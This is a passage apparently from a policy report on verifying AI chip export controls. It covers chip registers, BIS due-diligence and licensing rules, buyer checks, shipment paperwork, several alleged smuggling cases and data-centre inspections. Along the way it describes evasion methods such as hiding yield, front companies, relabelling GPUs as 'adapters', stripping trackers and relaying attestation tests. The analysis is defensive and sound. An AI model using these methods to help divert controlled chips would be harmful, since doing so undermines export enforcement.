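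To hide 1,000 chips from this check, a packaging plant would have to persuade a memory maker to leave 5,000 memory stacks out of its records, or falsely report that many as broken. The check is weaker with Samsung, which makes memory and also fabricates and packages logic chips, so it could adjust both sets of figures.

The calculation gives an upper limit on the number of chips, and it works only if the auditor accounts for each product separately. The H200 uses more and larger memory stacks, and Google's and AMD's accelerators use memory from the same supply. The check would miss a chip designed to use ordinary memory, though such a chip would usually be worse at training large models.

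Interposer counts allow a similar calculation. Each CoWoS package needs an interposer, the slice of silicon that connects its parts, so the number produced also limits the number of finished chips. But TSMC makes many of its own interposers, so the memory records are the more independent source.

### Hidden yield, scrap and older chips

A dishonest factory's best opportunity to hide chips is to underreport its yield, the share of dies that work. Roughly 60 dies the size of an H100's fit on a wafer. Suppose a factory processes 210 wafers, or 12,600 dies, and 80% of them work. If it reports a yield of 70%, the register will show 8,820 good dies when there are really 10,080, and the factory can divert the other 1,260 without leaving a gap in the register.

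Yields vary, especially in the first months of a new product, so a reported yield of 70% is not necessarily suspicious. An auditor would have to examine the logs from the testing machines and compare the claimed yield with those for similar lots. Hiding a tenth of a factory's output would require quite a few engineers to stay silent, so whistleblower programmes and interviews could also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends both for checking claims, including those about chip production.

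Even if the factory has reported the yield honestly, the auditor still needs to know what happened to the failed dies. Nvidia sells the H100 with some of its processing blocks switched off, because too many dies would be thrown away if every block had to work. A die that falls just short of Nvidia's standard might still be good enough for someone who can't buy an H100 legally. A register should therefore list failed dies by the number stored in their fuses and keep those entries open until someone has watched the dies being crushed. Weighing a bin of scrap wouldn't be enough, since broken silicon from cheaper wafers weighs the same.

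Chips made before the register opens are a larger problem. In Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown of the 4.5 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI could not match to a named company, about 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even chips with a known owner may be in an unknown building. Epoch AI identified facilities holding only 15% of the world's leading chips, or about 3 million, though it looked only for large sites.

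Nvidia and the server builders could supply old serial numbers and the names of the first buyers. Owners would have to declare the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that fitting a second processor beside an older chip could give it some of the functions built into newer chips. This would help only with chips that their owners declare. Someone might also try to pass off a new, unregistered chip as an old one, so inspectors should check the production lot recorded in the chip's fuses.

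### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

A factory can count its dies correctly and still send them to the wrong customer. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

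CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. In April 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, gave Reuters an estimate of nearly 3 million. Neither figure comes from a published count by TSMC, and both refer to dies, which are not yet usable accelerators. Huawei's later Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs.

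A chip register alone would probably not have prevented this. TSMC knew how many dies it had made, and the register would have shown them as belonging to Sophgo. Prevention required someone to ask why a company of Sophgo's size wanted so many large AI dies, or to notice that the design resembled Huawei's. The evidence came instead from an outside laboratory that opened a finished product. A register of numbers stored in the dies' fuses would have helped investigators trace the die faster, since they could have read its lot and looked up who ordered it.

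### What chip factories must ask their customers

BIS introduced new duties for factories and packagers in January 2025, about three months after the discovery. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) presents them partly as help for companies that had asked how to comply. When a factory or packager exports an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip is for a data centre, and therefore controlled, unless it can show otherwise.

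There were three ways to do so. A designer that BIS trusted could vouch for the chip. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), the factory could also package the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries and verify the transistor count, or an approved packaging firm could verify it. The usual limit was 30 billion transistors. An H100 has about 80 billion, so a packager who counted honestly would be unlikely to mistake one for a phone chip.

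"Approved" designers and packagers are on a list of companies that BIS considers unlikely to divert chips, and a government committee decides on each application. "Authorized" designers qualify more easily, mainly by having their headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries, mostly US allies. This was meant to be temporary. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, after 13 April 2026, a designer would also need to have applied for approved status, and would lose its authorized status 180 days after applying. In April, BIS (2026) moved the 13 April date to 31 December 2026.

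The November 2026 rule is much stricter about where a designer comes from. National Law Review explains that a designer can no longer use the two routes based on counting transistors if it or its ultimate parent company is in one of the country groups that already needed licences for AI chips, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer must generally be approved or authorized. A factory or packager also needs a licence to send a controlled data-centre chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

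Under these provisions, TSMC would need a licence to fill an order like Sophgo's. A front company with a German address and a hidden Chinese owner is harder to stop, because it might appear to qualify as authorized and the factory would have to find the owner itself. National Law Review therefore advises factories to screen designers again by both location and ultimate parent company.

### The designers who are affected

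The effects reached TSMC's customers within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC would halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. Smaller numbers denote newer manufacturing processes. Chinese designers would mostly have to use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

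Some complaints come from companies with no obvious connection to AI training. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held shipments for designers outside China. Nikkei's unnamed source objected that the rule affects processors for phones and self-driving cars, and predicted that it would hurt many Asian start-ups. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause, and nobody has said how many shipments it involved.

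Since January 2025, factories had already been working under a presumption about 16-nanometre chips similar to the one Tom's Hardware describes as new. The November change was to how a designer could overcome the presumption. A German company with a small phone chip can still rely on a transistor count, but a Malaysian start-up with the same chip cannot. The start-up can reasonably complain that a 10-billion-transistor chip is clearly not an H100, whoever owns the company. The best reply is that a transistor count is reliable only if the packager is honest, and BIS had come to doubt the honesty of some packagers.

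Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so any without approved status face immediate disruption. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports concern that Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms will suffer, because they used the approved-packager route to process foreign designers' orders quickly. BIS closed much of that route to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) encourages companies to consider raising their concerns before the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

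### Who would keep the register

BIS is the obvious agency to keep an American register, and it already receives some of the information. Under the November rule, sellers that ship AI chips without a licence to US-owned users in the five newly restricted countries must report every month. According to National Law Review, the reports must give the companies and their ultimate parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date. Adding serial numbers, which aren't on that list, would let an inspector compare the reports with the chips in a rack of servers.

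An international agreement would need someone else to run the register, since China would be unlikely to accept one run by the US Commerce Department, and the United States would not accept one run from Beijing. A joint body could run it, but its staff would include people from rival countries, and much of the information factories hold is commercially sensitive. For example, customers could use a factory's yield to bargain over prices, and orders for memory can reveal an unannounced product.

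The register's keeper doesn't need all of this information in one place. Inspectors could examine yields and scrap at the factory and send the register only the identities of finished chips. Memory makers could report total deliveries by type of stack, without disclosing prices or customers. If the totals didn't match, inspectors would have grounds to ask for the underlying orders. Companies would probably also want limits on who could look up a chip's owner, because a complete list would show how much computing power each competitor had.

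## Checking buyers, resellers and shipments

After a server builder receives the registered chips, the next handoff is the sale of the servers. Diversion is easiest to prevent before the servers leave the warehouse. BIS expects sellers to carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, an inquiry into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. An auditor repeats parts of that inquiry, then follows the shipment's papers from the order to the data centre.

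### Who the buyer is

Exporters commonly collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also obtain the names of the customer's directors, large shareholders, parent companies and the people who ultimately own it, along with the address where the chips will run. The buyer would also sign a statement that it won't use the chips for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

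The seller then compares these names with US government lists. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive specified American goods. Other lists cover military users, people under financial sanctions, people who have lost their export privileges, and buyers whose good faith BIS could not confirm. Commercial software can search the lists together with corporate filings, which can reveal that a buyer's director also runs a company on one of the lists. The software can miss such links when its data is incomplete, and some countries' business registers don't name the real owners.

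A smuggler can get around the lists by founding a new company. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* gives the example of ALX Solutions, the Californian company in the August 2025 case about forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. It was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it allegedly smuggled. A company that new was unlikely to be on a list, but anyone could have looked up its founding date. Many legitimate data-centre companies are also new, so a recent founding date is a reason to ask questions rather than refuse the order.

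It is useful to check what business a buyer was in before it sought AI chips. In November 2025, US authorities announced charges against four men over Nvidia GPUs that allegedly travelled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China (Fortune, 2025). The buyer was a Florida company called Janford Realtor, and its name alone was reason to ask why an estate agent needed GPUs. Prosecutors said that Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

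Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the effectiveness of such comparisons as low, because a better-funded smuggler can buy or set up a company that plausibly needs a lot of computing power. They rate fuller KYC checks as medium. Both happen before export, so neither shows what an approved buyer does later.

Checks stop some orders. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an indictment over servers allegedly bound for China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. But prosecutors allege that the group set out to get its servers from a Californian hardware company, and a buyer refused by one seller can try another. Sellers could warn each other about refusals, though an honest buyer would then need a way to correct a mistake.

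Somebody also has to check that sellers make these inquiries. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that independent auditors, accredited by BIS, review the files for any customer who buys more than a set number of chips in a year. BIS could compare the files with its shipment records and look for large customers with no file, which would catch a seller who failed to mention a customer. BIS has no such accreditation system yet.

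### Whether the buyer could run the order

A buyer planning to divert chips can rent a respectable address much more easily than it can secure ten megawatts of power. In May 2025 guidance, BIS listed a data centre's lack of suitable infrastructure as a sign of possible diversion. Morrison Foerster advises sellers to confirm independently that the power, cooling and floor space can support the claimed order.

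The 1,250 servers in the Malaysian order draw roughly 10 megawatts, or 8 kilowatts each. If the buyer's lease provides 2 megawatts, the buyer can run only 250 of them. The whole order also needs 313 racks, at four servers to a rack. The buyer might have an innocent explanation, such as a second building that opens in the spring, but it should then be able to produce the building permit and the electricity contract.

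The buyer shouldn't be the only source for these papers. A front company can send a real data centre's lease with the tenant's name changed, or describe a site that already houses another company's servers. The auditor should find the data-centre operator's phone number independently and ask the operator whether it has reserved space for this customer.

Capacity checks don't catch small orders. Twenty-seven servers need only about 216 kilowatts, which a moderately large data centre can easily spare. Sellers should add up all of a customer's orders, including those placed through different resellers, before comparing the total with the site's capacity. A central register would help, because no single seller sees every order.

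### Warning signs in the order and the payment

BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", including an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs and a request for equipment unsuited to the place where the buyer says it will go. Morrison Foerster adds requests to relabel or repackage goods, odd storage arrangements, routes through common transshipment hubs, and customers who can't explain what they want the chips for or who else will use them.

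The ALX complaint alleges several such signs in one business. The defendants allegedly described controlled chips as low-technology goods that need no licence, and sold to companies that showed no sign of having used such equipment or being able to run it. They named freight forwarders as the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the goods. About $1 million came from a company in China that did not appear on any of the shipments, and ALX failed a BIS check on its declared end user in Singapore.

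A payment from a company other than the buyer is probably the best of these clues. A smuggler can write an invoice to anyone, but the bank records who sent the money. A parent company or lender may have an honest reason to pay, so the seller should ask for the group's accounts or the loan agreement. If the payer is an unrelated trading company, the seller should not ship until it knows why that company paid.

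### The papers for one shipment

If the buyer passes, the auditor checks the documents. Avellar and Grunewald describe two stages, first checking that the export was lawful and then that the goods moved as declared. The table covers the main documents for both stages.

| Document | What it establishes | Who could falsify it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, or the exception claimed | That BIS allowed this export, or that the exporter says it needed no licence | An exporter who gives BIS false facts | BIS's own records |
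| Purchase order | What the buyer asked for | The buyer | The capacity of its site |
| Commercial invoice | The price and the named buyer | The seller | The bank transfer |
| End-use statement | The buyer's promise about user, place and purpose | The buyer | Business registers and the data-centre operator |
| Export filing | What the exporter told the US government before departure | The exporter, or a forwarder acting for it | The import declaration abroad |
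| Packing list | Which servers are in which crate | Whoever packed or repacked the crates | The builder's serial numbers |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | That a carrier accepted a number of packages for a destination | The shipper, who supplies the description | The carrier's tracking data and the weight |
| Warehouse receipt | That somebody took delivery | The recipient | The packing list |

Some of these documents prove less than they appear to. When an exporter files its shipment details, the government's system issues a transaction number, which proves that the exporter filed something but not that the details were true. A waybill has a similar limit because the carrier has counted the crates but normally hasn't opened them.

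The end-use statement is the easiest to falsify because the buyer only has to lie in writing. It is still worth having, because a buyer who signs one and then quietly resells may have made a provably false statement. The Aperia prosecutions in Singapore are based on such statements and don't require Singapore to enforce US export law.

An auditor can use serial numbers to match a shipment's documents to each other, but only some of the documents include them. Export filings and waybills usually give quantities and weights instead. The builder's shipping record, the packing list and the warehouse receipt should list the serial number of each server. The auditor therefore uses the waybill to link a crate to a journey, and the serial numbers to match the servers packed in the crate to those that arrived.

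The auditor of the Malaysian order could pick 20 servers at random from the builder's shipping record rather than the data centre's receiving log, which won't list diverted servers. If a sampled serial number is missing from the log, the server may be lost, late or in another country. If the log contains a number that the builder never shipped, somebody has mistyped it or faked a label. An entry dated two days before the aircraft landed suggests that the recipient copied the packing list without checking the crates.

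Successfully tracing one server does not show that the rest of the order went where it was supposed to. EconoTimes reports an August 2026 indictment in Taiwan alleging that 74 of 130 Nvidia B300 servers entered China. An auditor who asked about only one server could easily have picked one of the 56 not alleged to have entered China.

Avellar and Grunewald think language models could review much of the paperwork that exporters would upload to a platform run by BIS. That should make mismatched names and quantities easy to find, but it won't detect forged documents that are consistent with each other. At least one document in each trace should therefore come directly from a carrier, a bank or a data-centre operator rather than from the exporter.

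### What a seller answers for after resale

An American seller is liable for a reseller's diversion if it had "knowledge" of it, which under the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability. Investigators can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or wilful avoidance of them. A seller that asks about a warning sign should therefore keep a record of the answer.

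A requirement to inquire about a strange order can be read loosely or strictly. A sales manager who questions the order and receives a polite letter about a new data centre can probably say afterwards that the company inquired. On a stricter reading, the letter resolves nothing unless somebody checks it. A prosecutor has to show a court which reading fits the facts, often years later and with the reseller abroad.

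The rule of November 2026 narrows this leeway for one kind of sale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must be able to show how a foreign data centre vets its own customers. Previously, a buyer's silence could be convenient for the supplier. Now, if the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier settles the matter before shipping.

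None of this helps much once the servers have passed through several small resellers. According to The Straits Times, preliminary investigations in the Aperia case indicated that Dell and Super Micro servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the 917 servers Aperia allegedly resold went to two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, in which the same man held senior positions. Prosecutors have charged him and both companies. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports that an Aperia executive denies the charges against him.

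Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly bought the servers from Aperia, about 22 at a time, rather than from Dell or Super Micro. An American auditor would need Aperia's books to learn of those sales, and both buyers' books to learn of any resale. By then each sale is too small to stand out, and the seller may have few staff and keep few records.

A builder could require resellers by contract to report every onward sale, admit auditors, and impose the same terms on their own buyers. Katten recommends that data centres adopt similar terms that ban restricted resale and let them audit, suspend or end a contract. Honest resellers may resist, because a builder that knows who their customers are can sell to them directly. An independent auditor could hold the names instead and disclose them only if a serial number went missing. Contract terms would not deter a reseller that intends to disappear.

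### Earthmade and the servers for Kuala Lumpur

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. He is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers with restricted GPUs to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Everything below about the scheme is an allegation, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

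Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others gave American manufacturers false papers naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence at the time. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that he ordered 27 servers in January 2024 for $7.614 million, or about $282,000 each. A packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. But the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, citing the indictment, reports that a co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

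If this is right, the packing list was accurate. The servers did travel to Kuala Lumpur, so an auditor who compared the list with the waybill and tracking data would have found that they matched. There was no receipt from a data centre in Malaysia that listed the 27 serial numbers and had been confirmed with the data centre itself. If the manufacturer had required one before accepting the next order, it would have lost one shipment instead of many. At $282,000 each, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers.

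Checking the named customer might have worked even earlier. An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ bắt nghi phạm tuồn máy chủ AI*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, relays an allegation that Lui used a false identity to create records for a Malaysian customer with no real business there. It also describes 92 servers that allegedly went through Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong to a company in Hangzhou. Checking Earthmade's line of business would have been less useful. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that Earthmade's website offered a range of servers, so its selling servers would not have seemed unusual.

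Earthmade also allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies seldom have a use for the servers they carry, so Earthmade's bank could have asked why these two were paying for them. The manufacturer wouldn't have noticed the payments because it was dealing with Earthmade. An auditor with access to the bank records and the end-use statements would have had a strong reason to stop the shipments.

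If customs services routinely exchanged the kind of information discussed in the email to the Malaysian official, BIS might have learned of the onward shipment from Malaysia without opening any crates.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the "adapters"

Operation Gatekeeper, which US prosecutors announced in December 2025, involved falsely labelled goods. In part of the case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texan company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

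The charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were still allegations when the department announced them. The complaint against Gong alleges that his associates obtained GPUs through straw buyers, who buy in their own name for somebody else. The buyers allegedly claimed the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones that said SANDKYAN, a company that doesn't exist. Morrison Foerster notes that the paperwork called the goods "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers".

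A seller of the GPUs supposedly bound for American customers would have seen a domestic sale, with no export filing to inspect. The useful check was again to confirm delivery, in this case to the American customer's own data centre. If the delivery address was a warehouse, the seller should have asked where the chips would go next.

By the time the goods reached the port, the labels matched the export papers, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. But a search for SANDKYAN would have turned up no manufacturer of adapters, and an officer who opened a crate would have found circuit boards that look nothing like adapters and are worth tens of thousands of dollars each. Changing the outer label also does not change the number in the chip's fuses, so somebody who connected one of the GPUs to a test machine could have identified it from a register.

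The complaint against Yuan suggests that an inspection depends on the honesty of the people who conduct it. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China. After the authorities detained some equipment, he also allegedly discussed what story to tell them. An auditor should therefore choose the inspectors, or at least not accept a report from inspectors the shipper hired.

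### Goods in transit

Opening crates can uncover misdeclared chips. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport examined 72 servers declared as computer parts and found AI chips worth 52.9 million ringgit, about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The servers were in a free trade zone, awaiting shipment abroad. Customs services can open only a small share of the crates that pass through a busy airport, so they need a good reason to choose one, such as a mismatch between its weight, value and description.

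US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments already under investigation, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, which The Nation Thailand published as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Dell told Reuters it was not aware of such a government initiative, and Nvidia denied installing secret trackers in its products.

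A tracker can reveal a detour that no document shows. Trackers suit criminal cases better than routine audits, because a tracker gives only the position of whatever it is attached to. A smuggler who moves the servers into new boxes leaves behind any trackers on the old ones, and one of Reuters' sources had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. Reuters couldn't establish how often agents used trackers.

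Ordinary shipments need something cheaper and less secret, such as a numbered seal that breaks when somebody opens the crate or container. The shipper writes the number on the packing list, and the recipient checks it on arrival. If customs officers have to break a seal, they should record the old number and fit a new seal. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the crate through the sealed opening, but it can't show that the shipper packed what it declared. It also doesn't help if the whole crate goes to the wrong country.

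Freight forwarders can help with this, since they book the flights and know when the customer changes the destination. An auditor should ask the forwarder directly for its booking and delivery records. If the forwarder is listed as the ultimate consignee, as in the ALX complaint, the user's name is still missing from the papers, and the seller should get it before the goods move. The auditor should also ask whether the forwarder issued its own waybill for the next leg.

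The last step in the trace is for the data centre to confirm delivery. Within a few days of the scheduled arrival, it would send the seller a list of the serial numbers received, with the date and photographs of the seals. The seller would compare the list with its own record and report any server still missing after, say, two weeks. The seller should request this confirmation using contact details it found itself, because a reseller can easily supply an email address that leads back to the reseller.

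In the Malaysian example, this requires one more message and a comparison of 1,250 numbers, which a computer can do instantly. The confirmation doesn't show where the servers are a month later.

### Licences for five countries

Until November 2026, much of this checking fell to sellers, because most exports of AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence. Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion. Katten says BIS decides each application individually and considers the destination country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS. Shipments already in transit could continue without a licence if they arrived within 30 days.

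The licence application gives auditors a useful new record because it fixes the user and the quantity before the goods leave. BIS can refuse a buyer whose site is too small, or attach conditions to a licence. For certain chips going to China, a January 2026 BIS rule makes approval depend partly on rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks by the ultimate consignee to prevent unauthorised remote access. Similar conditions in a licence for Malaysia could require serial numbers and delivery confirmation.

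The rule doesn't require a licence if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. Instead, the exporter includes the sale in its monthly report to BIS. This exemption covers the large American cloud companies, which own many of the region's data centres, and lets BIS concentrate on less familiar buyers.

The exception probably makes sense for a company the size of Microsoft, which has a great deal to lose. But an American address is generally poor evidence that a buyer is honest, and Earthmade, Janford and Hao Global were all American. Being American wouldn't by itself have exempted their exports, because the exception depends on who finally receives or uses the chips. However, a smuggler could form an American parent company, give it a Malaysian subsidiary and name the subsidiary as the user. BIS would learn of the sale from a report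 filed after the servers had left. The exporter should therefore confirm the headquarters and the site as carefully as it would if the sale needed a licence.

### How Singapore, Malaysia and the industry responded

In response to the rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use it to evade them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said the government knows how data centres there use their chips, and he offered to arrange for American officials to check. He expected some loss of transshipment trade but was more concerned about chips for local companies. The two governments then agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted users.

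On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of buyers so that customs could watch for equipment leaving the country again, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government plans to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicates the requirements.

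This is a problem for a country that has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of advanced American AI chips since July 2025. The system relies on exporters to apply for permits, so smugglers can avoid it by not applying. If customs had a list of imports, officers could see that a company had received 216 H100s and ask where they were. Because they have no such list, they have to catch the chips as they leave the country, as they did at the airport in June.

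BIS could supply part of the list from its licences and monthly reports. The list would be less complete for servers that entered through a reseller in a third country, and exporters might object to sharing their customers' names. As a compromise, Malaysian customs could send BIS the serial numbers on an import declaration, and BIS would tell them only whether the numbers match an approved shipment.

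Malaysian officials and companies worry about what the US chip rules could cost. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in Malaysian data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance and support. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that in its worst case the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The second finance minister played down the impact and said Malaysia would comply.

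Slow licensing decisions would hurt honest buyers most. A data-centre company pays for its building and loans whether or not the servers have arrived, and it could lose a tenant if a licence takes six months. BIS could shorten the wait for buyers who volunteer their ownership records, electricity contracts and delivery confirmations, since an auditor would ask for these anyway. A smuggler could still forge the first two, but would have more trouble getting a real data centre to confirm delivery of servers it never received.

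## Inspecting chips where they are installed

To find out whether servers are still in a data centre months after delivery, an inspector can visit, watch over video or ask the owner to send in particular chips. Each method compares the equipment with a list of what should be there, so the obvious way for a smuggler to cheat is to show the inspector something that looks like what is on the list.

### A visit, step by step

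In the inspections Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company sends BIS or the auditor its export licence, end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, a map of the racks and an inventory with serial numbers before the visit. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors.

The inspector uses these papers and the seller's own records to list the serial numbers that should be on site, leaving out any equipment the company has lawfully sold or scrapped.

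The inspector then picks a random sample of serial numbers from the list, large enough to detect a shortage of the size that matters. The company shouldn't learn which ones until the inspector is inside the building, because with a week's notice it could bring back just those servers. It also makes sense to choose racks on the map and check that the servers in them are on the list. A server that isn't listed may be on loan from a neighbour for the day. If the company has two sites, inspectors should visit both on the same day, so that it can't show them the same servers twice.

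On arrival, inspectors check the company's representatives against the names and credentials it sent in advance, to catch anyone using a false identity. Avellar and Grunewald report that a defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly attended an inspection posing as an assistant from the local law firm.

Physically checking the chips is slow because a server's serial number is on its case, but its eight GPUs are inside, under large heat sinks. To read their labels, a technician has to shut the server down, slide it out of the rack and open it. Software can report the GPUs' serial numbers while the server runs, but the company controls that software. An inspector with limited time could read the cases of all the sampled servers, take the GPU numbers from the software, and open only a few servers. The labels also need a close look, since a sticker that someone has moved may have a lifted edge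 or traces of old glue.

Next, the inspector checks that the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming the result by attestation, in which a switched-on chip signs a random number. During this test, the server should be connected only to the inspector's laptop. Otherwise, a machine in the rack could forward the random number to the real chip in another country and pass back its reply.

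Inspectors also photograph the equipment, with the time and location recorded in each image, and save screenshots of the matching inventory entries. Their report lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and recommended next steps. BIS could consult the report when the company applies to renew its licence. The next inspector could use the photographs to check whether a label has moved.

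All this shows only where the chips were on one day. A second, unannounced visit would help, but it costs about as much as the first, and the company must already have agreed to let inspectors in without notice. BIS could make that agreement a condition of the licence.

### Cameras, video walkthroughs and return requests

Visits take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald also describe three alternatives that don't require the inspector to travel. They rate the effectiveness of the two video methods as medium, below that of visits and return requests.

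| Method | Main costs | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Travel and several days of inspectors' time | High, since outsiders enter the server rooms and open equipment | The company can stage equipment beforehand or move it afterwards |
| Fixed cameras | Secure cameras, installation and someone to review the footage | Mostly during installation, though filming continues | False video, and replicas that look real |
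| Video walkthrough | A few hours of staff time on both sides | Moderate, since staff must open racks on request | An employee of the company holds the camera |
| Return request | Shipping, a spare chip and trained staff at an embassy | Moderate, since the owner must take a working chip out of service | It tests only the chips requested |

Arms inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident containers, and a UN commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to hold a digital certificate that identifies it, so that nobody can substitute another device. Each camera would also be in view of at least one other, which would record any attempt to cover it. The Agency's cameras are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald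 found a commercial model with suitable certificates but could not confirm that it also stamps its footage with the time and location.

They worry most about AI-generated video of a compliant server room replacing the live feed. To make this harder, the auditor would control the encrypted video link and ask staff to do something unscripted during a session. The auditor could also use laser scanners to create a virtual perimeter around the racks, as some nuclear inspectors do, so a cheat would have to defeat two different systems at once.

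A camera can record servers leaving the data centre, which a one-day visit can't, but its footage can't distinguish a working server from a good replica. A camera on the loading bay would probably record most removals and reveal much less about the data centre's other tenants than cameras between the racks would.

In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and follows the auditor's directions, for example to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. The auditor can compare the number of racks, the layout and the serial numbers with the records. This works where fixed cameras aren't feasible and is quick enough to follow up a suspicious report within days. The employee could also switch on a server and run the attestation test, though an auditor watching from another country would find it hard to tell where all the cables go.

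Under a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check the chips and then return them. Owners would have to use an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, which reduces the risk that they secretly ship the chips from somewhere else.

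The deadline matters because a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours, so a smuggler given two weeks might retrieve a chip. Doing so in two days would require finding that chip among thousands, persuading the new user to shut down a server, and getting the chip through two customs services.

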